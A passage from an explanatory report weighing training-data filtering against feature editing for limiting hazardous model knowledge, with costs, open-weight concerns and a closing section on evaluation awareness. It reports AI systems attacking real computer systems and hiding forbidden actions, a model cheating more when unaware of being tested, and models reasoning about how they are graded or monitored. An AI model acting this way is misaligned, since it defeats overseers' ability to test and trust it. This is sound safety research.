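Filtering training data has a clearer benefit when the aim is to limit what a model knows. Models pretrained without information on how to subvert safety measures know much less about the subject but keep their general knowledge of machine learning. Such a model might still be inclined to evade its safeguards, but would be less able to do so.

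The most practical lesson from Engels and Nanda's work may be to choose the teacher model carefully. If a teacher's behaviours pass to its students despite filtering, its good behaviours should pass to them too. A developer could use reinforcement learning to train the desired behaviour into one model, then use that model to write the SFT answers for the next.

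## What each method costs and who can use it

A developer can't always use the method that works better. Developers have to filter data before they train a model, so filtering can't fix an existing one, and switching off features gives little protection once outsiders have the model's files. The two methods also cost very different amounts, especially when the first attempt fails.

### Costs for one model

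The figures in *Deep Ignorance* allow a rough comparison on a single model. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes two. The researchers who filtered viruses out of protein models assumed a price of $4 per chip-hour, and their figures imply about $3.30 per exaFLOP.

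The last two rows of the table are hypothetical and assume an SAE with 65,536 features trained on 500 million tokens. The language model's activity vector has 4,096 numbers, so the SAE would have 2 × 65,536 × 4,096 ≈ 537 million parameters.

| Expense | Amount of work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 22,800 exaFLOPs | $75,000 |
| Filtering its training text | 80 H100 chips for 1.5 days | $11,500 |
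| Training an SAE for one layer | 500 million × (2 × 6.9 billion + 6 × 537 million) ≈ 8.5 exaFLOPs | $28 |
| Training an SAE for each of the 32 layers | About 58 exaFLOPs | $190 |

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier accounted for 0.83% of the training computation, but by these estimates filtering cost about 15% as much as training. The chips probably spent much of the day and a half of filtering on tasks other than arithmetic, such as loading documents. The SAE estimates count only arithmetic, so they could also be too low by a factor of nearly 20. Even then, an SAE for every layer would cost about $4,000, far less than retraining the model.

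Filtering takes a smaller share of training computation as models grow, because the computation the classifier needs depends only on the amount of text. Running Rathi and Radford's 122-million-parameter token classifier on every token would add about 2% to the computation for their largest model, but less than 0.1% for a model with 70 billion parameters.

Expert knowledge can cost more than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues could rely on WMDP, which had already cost more than $200,000 to produce. A developer filtering out a less carefully documented hazard would have to pay for similar work first.

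### When a filter is wrong

O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that their strong filter hurt the model so little on most tests, even though it also removed many harmless documents. They came to think that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. However, they had text to spare, and needed to use only a small part of it twice to train the filtered models on 550 billion tokens.

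Dropping every document labelled medical would discard harmless text equal to roughly 9% of Rathi and Radford's collection. Losing that text would affect a developer with a smaller collection more. Token filtering keeps most of it, which is why Rathi and Radford think precision matters most when training text is scarce.

The larger expense is fixing a mistake discovered after training. If the filter was too strict, the developer can train the model further on the missing text. If the filter was too loose, or nobody thought of the hazard in time, the developer must retrain from scratch to get a properly filtered model. That would cost about $75,000 for the model in the table, and about $75 million for one trained with a thousand times as much computation.

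Even research teams can train only a limited number of models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped increasing the length of training once the unfiltered model could reach 50% on WMDP biology, and used their remaining compute to test different filters. A company can try filters on small models first, but the results might not carry over to large ones.

### When an edit is wrong

A developer can undo a bad feature edit by turning it off, so mistakes cost little and it is easy to try many versions. Running an edit also adds almost no work. To suppress 20 features in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a program has to measure the activity along 20 directions and then subtract them:

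2 × 20 × 4,096 ≈ 164,000 multiplications per token

The model itself performs about 6.9 billion operations, so the edit adds around 0.002%. Some SAEs keep only the strongest few features on each token. Finding those requires calculating all 65,536, which would add about 4%.

These calculations are less favourable for SAEs with very many features. If a model had an activity vector of 10,000 numbers and its SAE had 10 million features, the SAE would have 200 billion parameters, more than any model in the removal experiments.

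People's time probably costs more than the computation. Someone has to choose which features to switch off, at which layer and how strongly, then check what else has changed. An SAE is trained on the internal activity of one model, so much of this work has to be repeated when the company trains a new model.

The other drawback is lost performance. General knowledge scores fell by more than 30 points with the strongest refusal steering, and by less than one point with guardrails that acted only on suspicious inputs. Developers who plan to edit a model should therefore also budget for thorough testing, including tests of its written answers.

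### Who controls the finished model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep an edit in place, because users see only the replies. It can also turn the edit off for customers it trusts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the edit out, and can use the same kind of technique to weaken the model's safeguards. CRISP edits the weights themselves, so people who download the model can't simply leave the edit out, but further training may still reverse it.

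Filtering suits open-weight models better than switching off features does, because it leaves nothing for users to switch back on. O'Brien and colleagues note that these models have tended to trail the best closed ones by only six to twelve months. An ability that companies now control by keeping the model on their own computers could therefore soon appear in one that anyone can download and change.

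Few people can filter pretraining data, because few can afford to pretrain a large model. A university group or a small business can download a model and edit it, perhaps with a public sparse autoencoder, or filter the data they use to fine-tune it. A customer who can use a model only through a company's website can't edit it or filter its training data.

A third option for companies that run their own models is to check requests and replies with separate classifiers. Anthropic sells one model in two forms. Claude Fable is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

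When the first version came out in June, requests on some risky topics went to a weaker model instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5% of sessions and that some harmless requests would also be redirected.

This arrangement would be awkward with a filtered model, which would lack the knowledge the vetted customers want. The company would have to train a second version on the missing text, as Rathi and Radford suggest. But the arrangement leaves dangerous knowledge in the model that everyone uses. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1 is the same model, so its safety depends on the classifiers.

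Rathi and Radford doubt that such defences are enough, because attackers have got around them before with few resources. Anthropic had found no critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards when it released the model. Filtering the training data would still help if someone stole the weights, because the thief could run the model without the classifiers.

### What developers do now

Rathi and Radford write that most leading companies do some "basic" filtering of training data for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI's biosecurity filtering, for example, was for an open-weight model, the kind where filtering matters most.

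Anthropic's description is vaguer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists "deduplication and classification" among the methods Anthropic used to clean and filter the data. Deduplication removes repeated text. Classification could equally mean filtering out dangerous biology or badly written pages. Later system cards don't seem to have clarified this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the newest account of training and earlier ones.

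Anthropic uses SAE features mainly for testing. The Opus 4.6 card describes them as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour, alongside other ways of reading its internal activity. The product safeguards the company describes are classifiers, and it does not mention suppressing features in the models people use.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that reads a model's activations without a dictionary of features. The method trains two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe an activation vector in words, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Both copies are as large as the original model, so the method probably takes much more compute than an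 ordinary SAE, but auditors can read the results directly.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it had stopped prioritising a complete account of how models work. Lindsey writes that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more of it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models.

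The team also has urgent cases to investigate, in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic wants to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. It now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, although the team does not yet trust them as a main line of defence.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could solve directly and measure. Neither announcement is evidence about how well feature editing removes knowledge. But both companies seem more interested in reading a model's internal activity than in permanently changing it, and they may put less effort into the detailed dictionaries that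 precise editing needs.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers have proposed each method as a way to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test looks safer than it is.

A small experiment from November 2026 shows how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. Adding a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut this to 7%. The same sentence only reduced Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

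Anthropic looks for this awareness inside its models. In its automated audits, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each conversation, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice. 43% of Mythos 5.2's conversations reached that level, compared with 32% of Claude Opus 5's.

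These percentages show how often awareness mattered but not whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this for Mythos 5.2.

One way to estimate how a model's awareness of being tested affects its results is to suppress its internal representations of being in a test, then run the tests again. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6 in February, repeating its behavioural audits and its tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a review of the system card, reports that some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially following harmful instructions from whoever had set up the model, while results on most other tests changed little. The ordinary tests therefore probably made the model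 look slightly safer than it was.

Most of the usual drawbacks of editing matter less when a company audits its own model, because the company controls the weights, can test a model it has already trained, and never gives customers the edited copy. The audit may still be useful even if the edit makes the model a little worse at mathematics. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that Anthropic's earlier work of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the cases that persuaded him to favour practical interpretability.

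But the results are hard to interpret. An edited model might misbehave because it no longer suspects a test, or because the edit has disrupted its judgement. Auditors can check for disruption by steering the model along random directions at the same strength. This comparison showed that the apparent successes in *Ghost Hunt* were misleading.

The edit might also leave some of the model's awareness of being tested in place, which would make the results too reassuring. Auditors can't rule this out by checking whether the model mentions a test, because Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such unspoken suspicions by translating the model's activity into text, so their tool could help check whether an edit has worked.

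**Filtering out descriptions of tests.** Developers can instead keep a model from learning how they test it. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (2026), Cam Tice of the research group Geodesic proposes removing details of particular training environments, evaluations and oversight methods from the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. Developers would not have to remove every discussion of AI.

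The main aim is to make it less useful for a model to "metagame", which means to reason about how a task is graded or monitored instead of about the task itself. A model that suspects it is being tested may still not know which answer its examiners want, but it can work that out if it has read a detailed description of the test. Tice points to signs that models already reason about such things. GLM-5.3 has considered how its actions during training could affect its later behaviour, and Mythos 5.2 has reasoned in detail about how a common reinforcement learning algorithm strengthens some behaviours over others.

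Tice is confident that filtering would help somewhat, but says the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Geodesic is running experiments but has no results yet. The closest existing evidence is that filtering out information on how to subvert safety measures has worked. Filtering has worked best for removing knowledge, and the details of a particular test are also knowledge.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is more like a tendency than a piece of knowledge, and the model could acquire it without reading about any test. OpenAI has studied reasoning about grading and oversight that became more common during reinforcement learning, after pretraining. A model can also infer from the scenario that something is odd, for example if an email account contains exactly the secrets needed for blackmail. A model that can search the web could look up the descriptions of tests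 that were filtered out of its training data.

The filter would have to be narrow, because a model that knew nothing about AI safety would be a poor assistant for safety researchers and might give bad advice to officials who asked about AI policy. Filtering also makes sense only for text the model could otherwise have read. Anthropic's web data for Opus 4.6 ended in May 2025, so it could not have included a test that the company's researchers designed later and kept private.

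Auditors can suppress an existing model's awareness that it is being tested, while filtering could help only with the next model. A developer could do both, but filtering might make suppression harder. If a filtered model had only a vague idea of what a test is, its awareness might no longer have a clear direction for auditors to suppress. Li and colleagues found something similar with toxicity, which was harder to steer in models trained on clean text.
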